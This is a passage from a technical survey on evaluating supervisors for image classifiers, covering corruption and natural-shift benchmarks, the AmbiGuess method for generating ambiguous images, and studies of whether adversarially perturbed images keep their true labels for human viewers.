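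Networks with defences against attacks did worse. Mu and Gilmer tested one that had been adversarially trained with PGD, and its accuracy averaged 80.1%, but was only 44.6% on brightened digits. Earlier research had found that such a network becomes robust by treating each pixel as either black or white, with a cut-off near 0.5. Small attacks rarely push a pixel across the cut-off, but brightening the whole image can, which may explain the low accuracy on brightened digits.

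A corruption benchmark also stops being a good measure of general robustness if the classifier has trained on the same corruptions. When Mu and Gilmer trained their network further on all 31 corruptions, its average accuracy rose to 98.0%. When they left one out and tested on it, accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7% on average, so the network had learned very little about corruption in general. The same caution applies to a supervisor tuned on the test corruptions.

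A program can corrupt text by replacing random letters to imitate typing errors, or by replacing words with similarly spelled ones to imitate wrong autocorrections. The severity is the proportion of words changed. Unlike TextFooler, the program doesn't use the classifier or look for the most influential words. Keeping the correct label can be harder with text than with images. A slightly blurred 4 is still a 4, but a single autocorrection from "not" to "now" turns "not worth seeing" into a recommendation.

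### Photographs collected afresh

Corruptions are artificial even when they look realistic. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead collected new photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in the same way as the old ones and tested whether classifiers did equally well on them.

CIFAR-10.1 contains 2,000 images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, chosen to match the original mix of keywords. Two graduate students labeled them using the original instructions. ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that the makers of ImageNet had used, found by a search limited to a similar period. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class.

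All the classifiers they tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking hardly changed, and for CIFAR-10 a straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%.

A classifier that scores 95% on the old test set would score about 88% on the new one, and a classifier that scores 90% would drop to about 79%.

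One possible cause was that researchers had spent years tuning their classifiers to the old test images. The most recent classifiers, with the most tuning behind them, should then have lost the most. They lost the least. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and an experiment with the selection of ImageNet photographs supports this. They built three versions of the new test set from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels, which differed in how many workers had picked each image:

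| How the images were selected | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of data cleaning thus changed accuracy by about 14 points, and whether the new images are "harder than ImageNet" depends on that detail. The size of the drop is also disputed. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that puts the drop below 3.6%.

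Collected images are useful for testing supervisors because they are difficult without any deliberate distortion, but nobody knows exactly what makes them difficult. Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photographic filters or unusual poses as possible causes, but do not settle the question. In a small test on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old.

### ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that a model selected

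ImageNet-A falls between natural and adversarial data. Its 7,500 photographs are unaltered, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose them because a classifier got them wrong.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" collected photographs for 200 ImageNet classes, mainly from Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. The paper discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, it allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, it used hand selection to keep clear images that showed only one class. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network checks, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 in the final set.

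The researchers estimated that people still classify about 90% of the photographs correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the photographs, got about 2% right. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on usual ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The errors therefore transfer to other networks even though nobody altered the images. Many errors seem to come from shared flaws, such as relying on the background. The networks associated feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels, and they classified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

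ImageNet-A is a poor guide to how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because it leaves out all the photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The 15% rule also removes near misses, where the classifier gives the right class and a wrong one similar probabilities. These errors tend to be the easiest to detect from softmax confidence, so a supervisor's low score on ImageNet-A may partly reflect this rule.

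### Why ambiguous images are scarce

Existing test sets contain few ambiguous images. Weiss and colleagues inspected the 300 MNIST test images with the highest softmax entropy (the most evenly spread probabilities) and found 18 that were possibly ambiguous, only some of them clearly so. These make up less than 0.2% of the test set. There may be more among the images they did not inspect, but 18 images are too few to compare supervisors reliably.

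The usual methods of making test data do not make up for the lack of ambiguous inputs. Corruptions and adversarial attacks start from an image with a known label and are supposed to preserve that label, so an image that becomes ambiguous counts as a mistake. Data cleaning probably removes more ambiguous images, because doubtful photographs tend to drop out when several people have to agree that they show a given class. Photographs that fitted more than one class were deliberately excluded from ImageNet-A.

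### AmbiGuess, step by step

Weiss and colleagues designed AmbiGuess to produce ambiguous images without using the classifier or supervisor under test. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. AmbiGuess uses only two numbers, so every image corresponds to a point on a plane, called the *latent space*. Decoding a point between a cluster of 3s and a cluster of 8s may give a shape that could be either.

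The first step is to train an autoencoder on only two classes. If all ten digits were on the same plane, the path from the 0s to the 7s might cross the 4s, and the decoder would produce a clear 4 halfway. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so this takes at least 45 autoencoders. A problem with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, but most, such as SUV and bicycle, are irrelevant. Pickup and SUV is a relevant pair because a vehicle can plausibly be either.

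An ordinary autoencoder may leave no room between the two clusters, so AmbiGuess forces them apart. The designer chooses a target cluster for each class, for example centered on (−3, 0) and (3, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell encoded images from random points drawn from these target clusters, and the encoder learns to produce encodings that the discriminator can't tell from those points. If training succeeds, the encoded images fill the two target clusters and leave the region around (0, 0) almost empty.

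AmbiGuess then samples points from the region between the clusters. It divides the region into a grid, checks the centre of each cell, and discards cells where one class is clearly more likely than the other. It samples more often from the remaining cells where a small step on the plane changes the decoded image a lot, since otherwise many images would look nearly the same.

The discriminator also provides the labels. It gives each point a score for each of the two classes, and dividing both scores by their sum turns them into probabilities. For example, scores of 0.33 and 0.27 give a label of 55% for one class and 45% for the other.

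Finally, AmbiGuess filters the images by these labels. The two probabilities may differ by at most 0.25 in the test set and 0.4 in the training set, so an image labelled 55/45 can go into either set, while one labelled 65/35 can only go into the training set. Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders per pair and kept only those whose discriminator passed two checks. The discriminator had to assign more than 90% of ordinary images to the right class, and it had to be close to guessing (40% to 60% correct) when telling encoded images from random points. They released 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

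The labels are the least certain part of the method, because the discriminator learns from points in and around the clusters but has to label points in the gap between them, where it has seen few examples.

### Are the images really ambiguous?

Weiss and colleagues checked their images by running four types of neural network on them and averaging the results. Top-1 accuracy, the usual measure, should be about 0.5 for images that could equally well be either of two classes. Top-2 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the labelled class is among the network's two most likely classes, so it should be close to 1. Top-pair accuracy, which they introduced for this purpose, is stricter and counts an answer as correct only if the network's two most likely classes are the two that the image is meant to combine.

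They also tested AmbiguousMNIST, an earlier dataset by Mukhoti and colleagues. Some networks were trained only on ordinary images, and others also on ambiguous images from the same source as the test set.

| Test set | Training images | Top-1 | Top-2 | Top-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiGuess, MNIST | ordinary and ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| AmbiGuess, MNIST | ordinary only | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
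| AmbiGuess, Fashion-MNIST | ordinary and ambiguous | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| AmbiGuess, Fashion-MNIST | ordinary only | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| AmbiguousMNIST | ordinary and ambiguous | 0.72 | 0.91 | – |
| AmbiguousMNIST | ordinary only | 0.65 | 0.85 | – |

After training on both kinds of image, the networks came close to the ideal values on AmbiGuess's digits. Their first guess was right more often on AmbiguousMNIST, which suggests that many of its images are not very ambiguous. In fact, 37% of its images are labelled with only one class, so top-pair accuracy can't be calculated for that dataset.

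The rows for ordinary training show lower scores for AmbiGuess. A network trained only on ordinary images picked the intended pair for about a third of the ambiguous digits and 14% of the ambiguous Fashion-MNIST images. Such a network finds the images unfamiliar as well as ambiguous, so Weiss and colleagues added ambiguous images to the training data to measure the effect of ambiguity separately. But this makes the high scores weaker evidence, since the networks had learned from labels produced by the same generator. They might have learned patterns specific to that generator, even if the images don't look ambiguous to a person.

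Human judgement is the better test, but there is little of it so far. Weiss and colleagues checked 300 random images from each set themselves and found few bad digits, such as a clear 0 with a barely visible line through it that the discriminator had classified as a possible 1. The Fashion-MNIST images mostly look like one item laid over another. They may confuse people, but they are unrealistic, because a real object is hardly ever ambiguous between a shoe and a bag.

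### Why an uncertainty filter makes the test circular

Mukhoti and colleagues made AmbiguousMNIST by generating many digits with an autoencoder and filtering them with two techniques for predicting misclassification, one of which was softmax entropy. This was reasonable for their purpose, but Weiss and colleagues consider the set circular as a general test of supervisors, because supervisors use the same kinds of score.

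Suppose a generator produces 100 truly ambiguous digits, and a classifier's entropy is high on 70 of them and low on the other 30. If a filter keeps only the high-entropy images, a supervisor that flags high entropy will catch every ambiguous image left in the set, although it would have missed 30 of the original 100. A supervisor that works differently doesn't get this advantage and may look worse in comparison, even if it would have caught some of the 30 discarded images.

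Filtering with one network and testing another reduces the problem but does not remove it, because networks with similar training tend to be uncertain about the same images. AmbiGuess does not use uncertainty scores. It selects images with a discriminator that evaluates points in the latent space and is not a classifier or supervisor under test.

### Invalid inputs

The easiest way to obtain invalid inputs is to swap datasets. Weiss and colleagues gave Fashion-MNIST images to digit classifiers and MNIST digits to clothing classifiers. Both datasets have the same format, so the images need no conversion, and they are clearly invalid because no item of clothing is a digit. With richer photographs, the tester has to check that the second dataset contains none of the classifier's classes. Henriksson and colleagues had this difficulty in their experiment.

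Swapping in another dataset can make the task too easy. Pictures of clothing differ from digits in texture, outline and the amount of grey, so a supervisor can spot them without having learned anything about digits. The difficulty also depends on the direction of the swap. The autoencoder-based supervisor in the same study recognised clothing among digits almost perfectly but did no better than chance at recognising digits among clothing.

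Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O to provide harder cases. They took photographs from a larger version of ImageNet, removed those in the usual 1,000 classes, and kept the ones that ResNet-50 assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. A final selection by hand left 2,000 images. An image of a *Tyrannosaurus*, for instance, is invalid for a classifier that has a class for *Triceratops* but not for *Tyrannosaurus*. Because the photographs come from the same kind of source as the ordinary ones, a supervisor cannot rely on differences in style to detect them.

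The selection makes ImageNet-O circular too, but in the opposite direction from AmbiguousMNIST. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the images that softmax confidence fails to flag, so a supervisor based on softmax confidence is bound to do badly with ResNet-50. Its detection was also near chance with DenseNet-121, so the weakness is not peculiar to one network. Still, ImageNet-O is not a fair test of whether softmax confidence is worse than a supervisor whose failures were not used to select the images.

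### How natural are automatically generated inputs?

Software engineers have developed many *test generators*, programs that search for new inputs on which a given classifier fails. Like adversarial attacks, these programs use the classifier's responses. But many vary the numbers from which a generative model produces an image, rather than the pixels, so they can change a digit's slant or a dog's pose. The generated inputs are useful only if they still show what the tester believes they show.

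Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the classes. An unrealistic input can still be valid, such as an edited photograph that looks absurd but obviously shows a dog. A truly ambiguous digit may count as invalid under this definition because nobody can label it with confidence, so "invalid" covers more here than inputs that belong to none of the classes.

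Riccio and Tonella tested five generators. Automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched those of human assessors 78% of the time. These validators are autoencoders that reject an image if they cannot rebuild it accurately, and one of them, SelfOracle, was originally a supervisor for self-driving cars. Filtering test images this way and then using them to test an autoencoder-based supervisor creates the same circularity as with AmbiguousMNIST.

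Even a valid image may no longer have its original label. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. For each task, they started with up to 100 generated images that the classifier labelled correctly. A search program randomly changed the numbers underlying the images, kept the versions that brought the classifier closest to an error, combined them and repeated this up to 250 times. Two people from a pool of 364 participants judged each image to which the classifier no longer gave the original label.

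The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes and for two types of image generator. A GAN (generative adversarial network) learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and a diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step. The "Valid" column counts the images that both assessors recognised as belonging to the task, and the last column counts those that also kept their original label.

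| Images | Generator | Apparent errors | Valid | Valid with original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST digits | diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| House numbers | diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| ImageNet, pizza | diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

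When the diffusion model generated house numbers, only 4 of 95 apparent errors were clearly errors. In some of the others, the search may have turned a 3 into a valid 8, which the classifier correctly called an 8. A supervisor that accepts such an image is right, but the test counts it as a miss. The diffusion model did much better on the more complex photographs, perhaps because its developers originally trained it on colour images.

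Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make the images less valid or less likely to keep their label, but their results vary. For house numbers from the diffusion model, the proportion of valid images that kept their label fell from 58% with small steps to 18% with large ones, while for CIFAR-10 it rose slightly.

A generator can also appear to succeed by producing nonsense. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators. One of them, SinVAD, caused an error on every ImageNet photograph, but its outputs included plain black images. The generators that found more errors tended to produce less natural images. On CIFAR-10, for example, DeepFault caused errors on 90% of the original images and DeepHunter on 72%, but DeepHunter's images stayed much closer to the originals. One exception was AdvGAN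 on MNIST, which found the most errors and also had the best naturalness score. That score comes from a neural network that compares each image with its original, so it measures similarity, not whether a person would find the image natural.

Keeping the generator close to typical images can help. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied a technique called truncation, which moves the list of numbers w behind an image towards the average list w̄:

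w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

Truncation with ψ = 0.6 shrinks the distance from the average to 60%, while ψ = 1 leaves it unchanged. On MNIST, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 generated test images without truncation, 20 with ψ = 0.6 and 17 with ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 without truncation to 17 with ψ = 0.6. On Fashion-MNIST, almost all images were acceptable without truncation. With 25 images per setting, differences of a few images could be due to chance. Truncation also makes the images more alike, because it moves them closer to the average. At ψ = 0.6, the measured variety among the accepted MNIST images was about a fifth lower than without truncation.

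## Does a minimally altered input keep its true label?

An adversarial test gives each altered image the label of its original and counts any other output as an error. That is correct only if the altered image still belongs to the original class. The perturbation budget is meant to keep the change too small to matter, but the attack includes no check that it does. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, state the assumption explicitly, counting an altered image as misclassified if the output differs from the label that people gave the original.

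They also point out that it is hard to define the real class of a picture that no longer shows a real scene. The practical standard is what people call the image when they have enough time to look. If people agree on the original class, the image is adversarial in the intended sense. If they disagree with each other, the attack has produced an ambiguous image. If they agree on another class, the image needs a new label, and a classifier that outputs that class is right.

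### The decision boundary and the overlap between classes

Ambiguous inputs lie where two classes truly overlap, which can be away from the classifier's decision boundary. In a simplified example, a 1 gradually turns into a 7 as a bar grows at the top, with the bar's length t going from 0 to 1. People read the digit as a 1 up to t = 0.4 and as a 7 from t = 0.6, and disagree in between. Suppose a classifier has learned to switch at t = 0.7, and that its logit for 1 exceeds its logit for 7 by 20 × (0.7 − t).

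At t = 0.7 the logits are equal, so each class gets a probability of 50%, although every person sees a 7. At t = 0.5 people disagree, but the logits differ by 4, so the classifier predicts a 1 with 98% confidence. A supervisor that uses softmax confidence would flag the clear digit and accept the ambiguous one.

The digits between 0.6 and 0.7 are clear 7s that the classifier classifies as 1s. Weiss and colleagues make the general point that when the decision boundary lies outside the overlap between classes, the inputs between the boundary and the overlap are unambiguous but misclassified. More training data from that gap should improve the classifier, while more data from the overlap may not.

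An attack can use the gap by shortening the bar from 0.72 to 0.69, which changes the output from 7 to 1 even though the digit is still clearly a 7. Real images have hundreds or thousands of pixel values instead of a single t, so the boundary may also be close in a direction that means nothing to people. An attack in that direction can keep the bar the same length and make faint changes across the whole image.

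Weiss and colleagues expect ambiguous inputs to lie near the boundary of a well-trained classifier, but they do not expect every input near the boundary to be ambiguous.

### Hard images, ambiguous images and illusions

People also misclassify images, but Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) argue in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that this does not mean people have adversarial inputs of their own. They argue that this inference confuses adversarial inputs with three other things.

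Their argument starts from the definition of a targeted attack, which should be able to make a classifier assign any wrong class to any image with a tiny change. They take a photograph of bananas and change each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the change, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies the result as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile.

- Hard images are normal photographs on which errors are likely. Wichmann and Geirhos praise the dataset "Natural Adversarial Examples" (ImageNet-A) but reject its name, because nobody altered its photographs to cause the errors.
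- Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that can be a duck or a rabbit, support two readings from the start. The banana photograph does not.
- Visual illusions depend on a special arrangement, such as the lines of a Necker cube. Nobody knows how to turn any given photograph into an illusion by a tiny change. If someone found a way, the result would be a new type of illusion, but no known illusion fits the definition of an adversarial input.

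Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can make people see a crocodile in the banana photograph. They call this the "crocodile conjecture", acknowledge that the answer is strictly speaking unknown, and describe an experiment that could refute it. People would see the image in the centre of their view for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

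The argument separates the concepts well, but it covers only very small changes. A limit of 0.01 is about 2.6 steps on the 0–255 scale, a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Testing is needed to determine whether inputs keep their true labels at larger budgets.

### What people see when the target is an ordinary network

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) made an early test of whether minimally altered inputs keep their true label, using 349 participants recruited online. Their attack on an MNIST classifier changes few pixels but turns each one fully white. It made the classifier output the intended wrong digit 97% of the time, and successful attacks changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels.

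Participants first said whether an image was a digit and then which one. They named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They named 90% of altered digits correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels (112 pixels), and 71% when it had changed more. Most digits therefore kept their true label after the smaller changes. Participants also did better when the attack changed each pixel less. When it changed pixels by at most 0.7 of the full range, they did about as well as on the originals.

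People can notice that an image has been altered and still give it the same label. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked only whether each was altered. Each participant judged five versions of ten photographs, one unaltered and the others altered with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Most people missed the changes at 1/255. Participants recognised a majority of the altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

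Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small budgets are more dangerous, because a human operator could spot the larger changes. That makes sense for security, but the study does not show that any label changed. A bird under visible speckle can still clearly be the same bird, and nobody asked the participants what they saw. They had also seen examples beforehand, so people who are not expecting an attack would probably notice less.

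Elsayed and colleagues did ask for the class, but under conditions that made errors likely. Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The attack had a budget of 32/255 and targeted ten networks at once, each behind a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph, so that the amount of noise stayed the same but no longer matched the image.

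People made more errors with the attack than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a difference of between 4 and 9 percentage points in a matching experiment with 38 people. Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choice was cat or dog. Participants chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to see.

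Wichmann and Geirhos object that this was a special case. Participants got only about 75% right even without an attack, where guessing gives 50%, and the two classes were always related, unlike a banana and a crocodile. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time generally still see the original class. On their account, the true class stayed the same and the hurried participants were mistaken, so the test labels remain correct.

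Some of the effect remains when people have unlimited time. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, people were wrong on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. They think the perturbation may have covered important parts of some animals. In other experiments they used smaller perturbation budgets, from 2/255 to 16/255, and showed two versions of one photograph side by side, for example one altered towards "cat" and one towards "truck". When asked which looked more like a cat, people picked the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. This slight preference between two nearly identical pictures, neither of which shows a cat, is much weaker than a change of label.

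Researchers have also tested whether people can guess the machine's answer. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people often can, even for images that look like television static. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement with the machine fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. Either way, guessing that a computer would call a pattern a baseball is different from mistaking the pattern for a baseball.

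### Attacks on robust networks change what people see

All these attacks targeted networks without strong defences. Adversarial training makes a network ignore many of the faint, scattered changes that fool an ordinary one. An attack then has to alter something the network still relies on, which people are more likely to rely on too.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared the two cases directly. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it, then showed 119 people each resulting image for 200 milliseconds. Participants chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog, crab and insect.

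With an L2 budget of 30, attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, while attacks on a robust network changed about 90% of them. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category, within the same L2 limit, did not have this effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain the result.

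An L2 budget of 30 corresponds to a typical change of about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale, since the images have 150,528 colour values. This is small compared with the distance between two random ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, and people cope well with *random* noise of this size. But a budget of 8/255 per colour value allows an L2 change of at most about 12 on these images, and the 0.01 of the crocodile conjecture allows less than 4. Gaziv and colleagues therefore did not refute the conjecture. The targeted effect on people passed 10% at an L2 budget of about 9, so labels may start to become unreliable near 8/255 when the network is robust.

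Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested labels at that budget on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. The network has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it made 2,629 errors on 10,000 images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the altered versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

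The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, 25% lower than their accuracy on the originals. If they had classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%. The researchers had separately predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% as networks and training data grow. The agreement suggests that much of the remaining gap could come from wrong labels, which a better classifier cannot overcome.

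Bartoldson and colleagues kept an image's original label if at least two of the four raters chose it, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. They called the other 727 images "invalid" because these no longer clearly showed the labelled class. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

This estimate is rough. The three raters were a small and unrepresentative group from the research team, and some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack, since CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and the raters also made errors on the originals. But the raters were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, which shows that the attack itself caused many of the errors.

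Fort (2025) reports a more informal observation in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Fort attacked a strong defence using perturbations within 8/255, then showed two of the altered images to a lecture audience with a short list of classes. Most people saw the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain. Fort argues that such cases should not automatically count as failures of the classifier, though two selected images cannot show how common they are.

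The same note describes a simpler way for an altered image to lose its true label. Other researchers had reported breaking this defence almost completely, but their program measured each round of changes from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change reached about 31/255 after four rounds and could grow to 160/255 after twenty.

### Robust networks still draw their boundaries elsewhere

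Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, provide evidence that robust networks' boundaries do not coincide with the real overlap between classes, even if attacks on these networks change what people see. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example with one labelling an image "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two classes.

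The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so most of the images were fairly clear to people. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time on the images made with it. The average has to be 50%, because the two classifiers used to make each image always disagree on it and exactly one of them matches any given answer. A better test is to compare people with 17 other robust classifiers on the same images. Those classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

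A robust network can also be too stable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual attack by changing MNIST digits so that people would see a different digit while the classifier kept its answer. They showed 100 such images, made by changing a limited number of pixels, to 40 people. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the images and on the original digit for 34. On the images whose digit had changed, networks that were more resistant to ordinary attacks tended to agree with people less often. Training a network to keep its answer under every change up to a given size teaches it the wrong answer when a change that small alters the true class.

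### When the label can be trusted

The original label is most reliable when the network is undefended and the perturbation budget is very small, because changes that people ignore are then enough to fool the network. It becomes less reliable as the network becomes more robust and fooling it takes larger or more meaningful changes.

Whether the label survives also depends on the type of data and the norm. In a digit made of pure black and white pixels, an L-infinity budget of 0.25 leaves every stroke at 0.75 or brighter and the background at 0.25 or darker, so the shape survives. A limit on the number of changed pixels doesn't protect the shape, because adding a short bar is enough to turn a 1 into a 7. On a small colour photograph, where the object may differ only slightly from its background, a budget of 8/255 can be too large to preserve the label.

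Wrong labels distort a supervisor's score. Suppose a supervisor had to judge the 2,629 supposed errors from Bartoldson and colleagues' study. Their percentages give roughly this division:

| What people see | Images | Is the classifier wrong? | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original class | 1,902 | Yes | Flag |
| The class that the classifier outputs | about 284 | No, by people's judgement | Accept |
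| No clear class | about 443 | Nobody can say | Flag |

A supervisor that responded ideally to all of them would flag about 2,345 images. Its detection rate would be 89%, because the 284 images it correctly accepted would count as misses. Another supervisor could score higher by flagging those 284 as well. A supervisor may also flag the 443 unclear images because they are ambiguous, and the test would still count them as detected adversarial inputs.

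Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the doubtful images from the benchmark, which raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the list of doubtful images comes from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would damage different images. They also checked only images where the network's answer differed from the original label. A tester should have people check a sample of the images where the two agree as well, because Tramèr and colleagues' digits show that a network can keep the old label after the picture has changed to show a different digit.

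## Is an adversarial input out of distribution?

Weiss and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution if the training data represented it so poorly that the network did not learn to handle it, and they list corruption and adversarial attacks as two ways of making such inputs. By contrast, Dario and colleagues consider an input from the same distribution as the training data in-distribution even if the model gets it wrong, and they give adversarial attacks as a known source of these "in-distribution errors".

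Whether an adversarial input counts as out of distribution affects which supervisor should catch it. Dario and colleagues want an out-of-distribution monitor to check only the inputs and reject unfamiliar ones before the model runs. They assign adversarial inputs to a separate "out-of-model-scope" monitor, which checks the model's internal activity or output for signs of a mistake. Some checks on the input alone are unlikely to catch an attack. For example, a monitor might compare an image's average brightness with that of the training images, but an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 can change that average by at most 8/255.

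Neither definition settles the question. An adversarial input is constructed so that the network fails on it, so it counts as poorly represented almost automatically under Weiss and colleagues' definition. Taken literally, Dario and colleagues' definition also puts an attacked image out of distribution, because an algorithm produced it and no camera would have. But a supervisor receives only the image, not a record of how it was produced. It can only score how unusual the image is, and that score depends on the measure used.

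### Pixels, density and features

An adversarial input is very close to ordinary data in pixel values, since it differs from the original image far less than two random photographs differ from each other.

An image can be close to a photograph and still differ from all photographs in some systematic way. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that ImageNet photographs of one class vary substantially in about 20 independent directions, although each photograph has 150,528 colour values. A small step in most of the other directions leads away from the region where photographs normally lie, even if nobody can see the difference.

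They also sampled images that a standard ResNet-50 assigned to a particular class, such as cat, with at least 90% confidence. These images varied in more than 130,000 directions. Most of the region that the network confidently classifies as cat is therefore unlike any cat in its training data, and the region is so large that some part of it lies close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to be more robust to attacks. The dimension is so high partly because the sampling method starts from random noise, which already varies in every direction, and adjusts it until the network is confident. The result still shows how little the noise has to change before the network confidently classifies it as a cat.

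Probability density gives a different answer from pixel distance. *PixelDefend* (2017) used a PixelCNN, a neural network that learns from the training images how probable an image is, and gave it no information about the classifier or the attacks. Under this model, ordinary CIFAR-10 test images looked like a fair sample from the training distribution. Images attacked with a budget of 8/255 did not, even when the attack was DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, which look for small changes.

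Adversarial inputs tend to have low density when the attack ignores density, but an attacker can avoid this. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed that typical adversarial images have low density, then changed the attack to search for both a wrong answer and a high density. The classifier misclassified the resulting images, which had a higher density than the originals.

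The third measure uses the features inside the model. An attack that changes the output must change the activity of at least the last layers, but the new activity can be more or less unusual. *GeoDetect* (2026) studied a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Attacks moved its image embeddings, the lists of numbers with which it represents images, in directions rarely seen among the embeddings of ordinary photographs. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) tested a distance measured in a CIFAR-10 classifier's features. Its AUROC on AutoAttack images was 0.72 with a budget of 8/255 but 0.51, about chance, with 4/255.

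One reason features may look ordinary is that an attack can add patterns typical of another class. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested this with small medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They altered each training image, within a budget of 4/255, until a network assigned it a randomly chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. To a specialist, the new training set would look like the old one with wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

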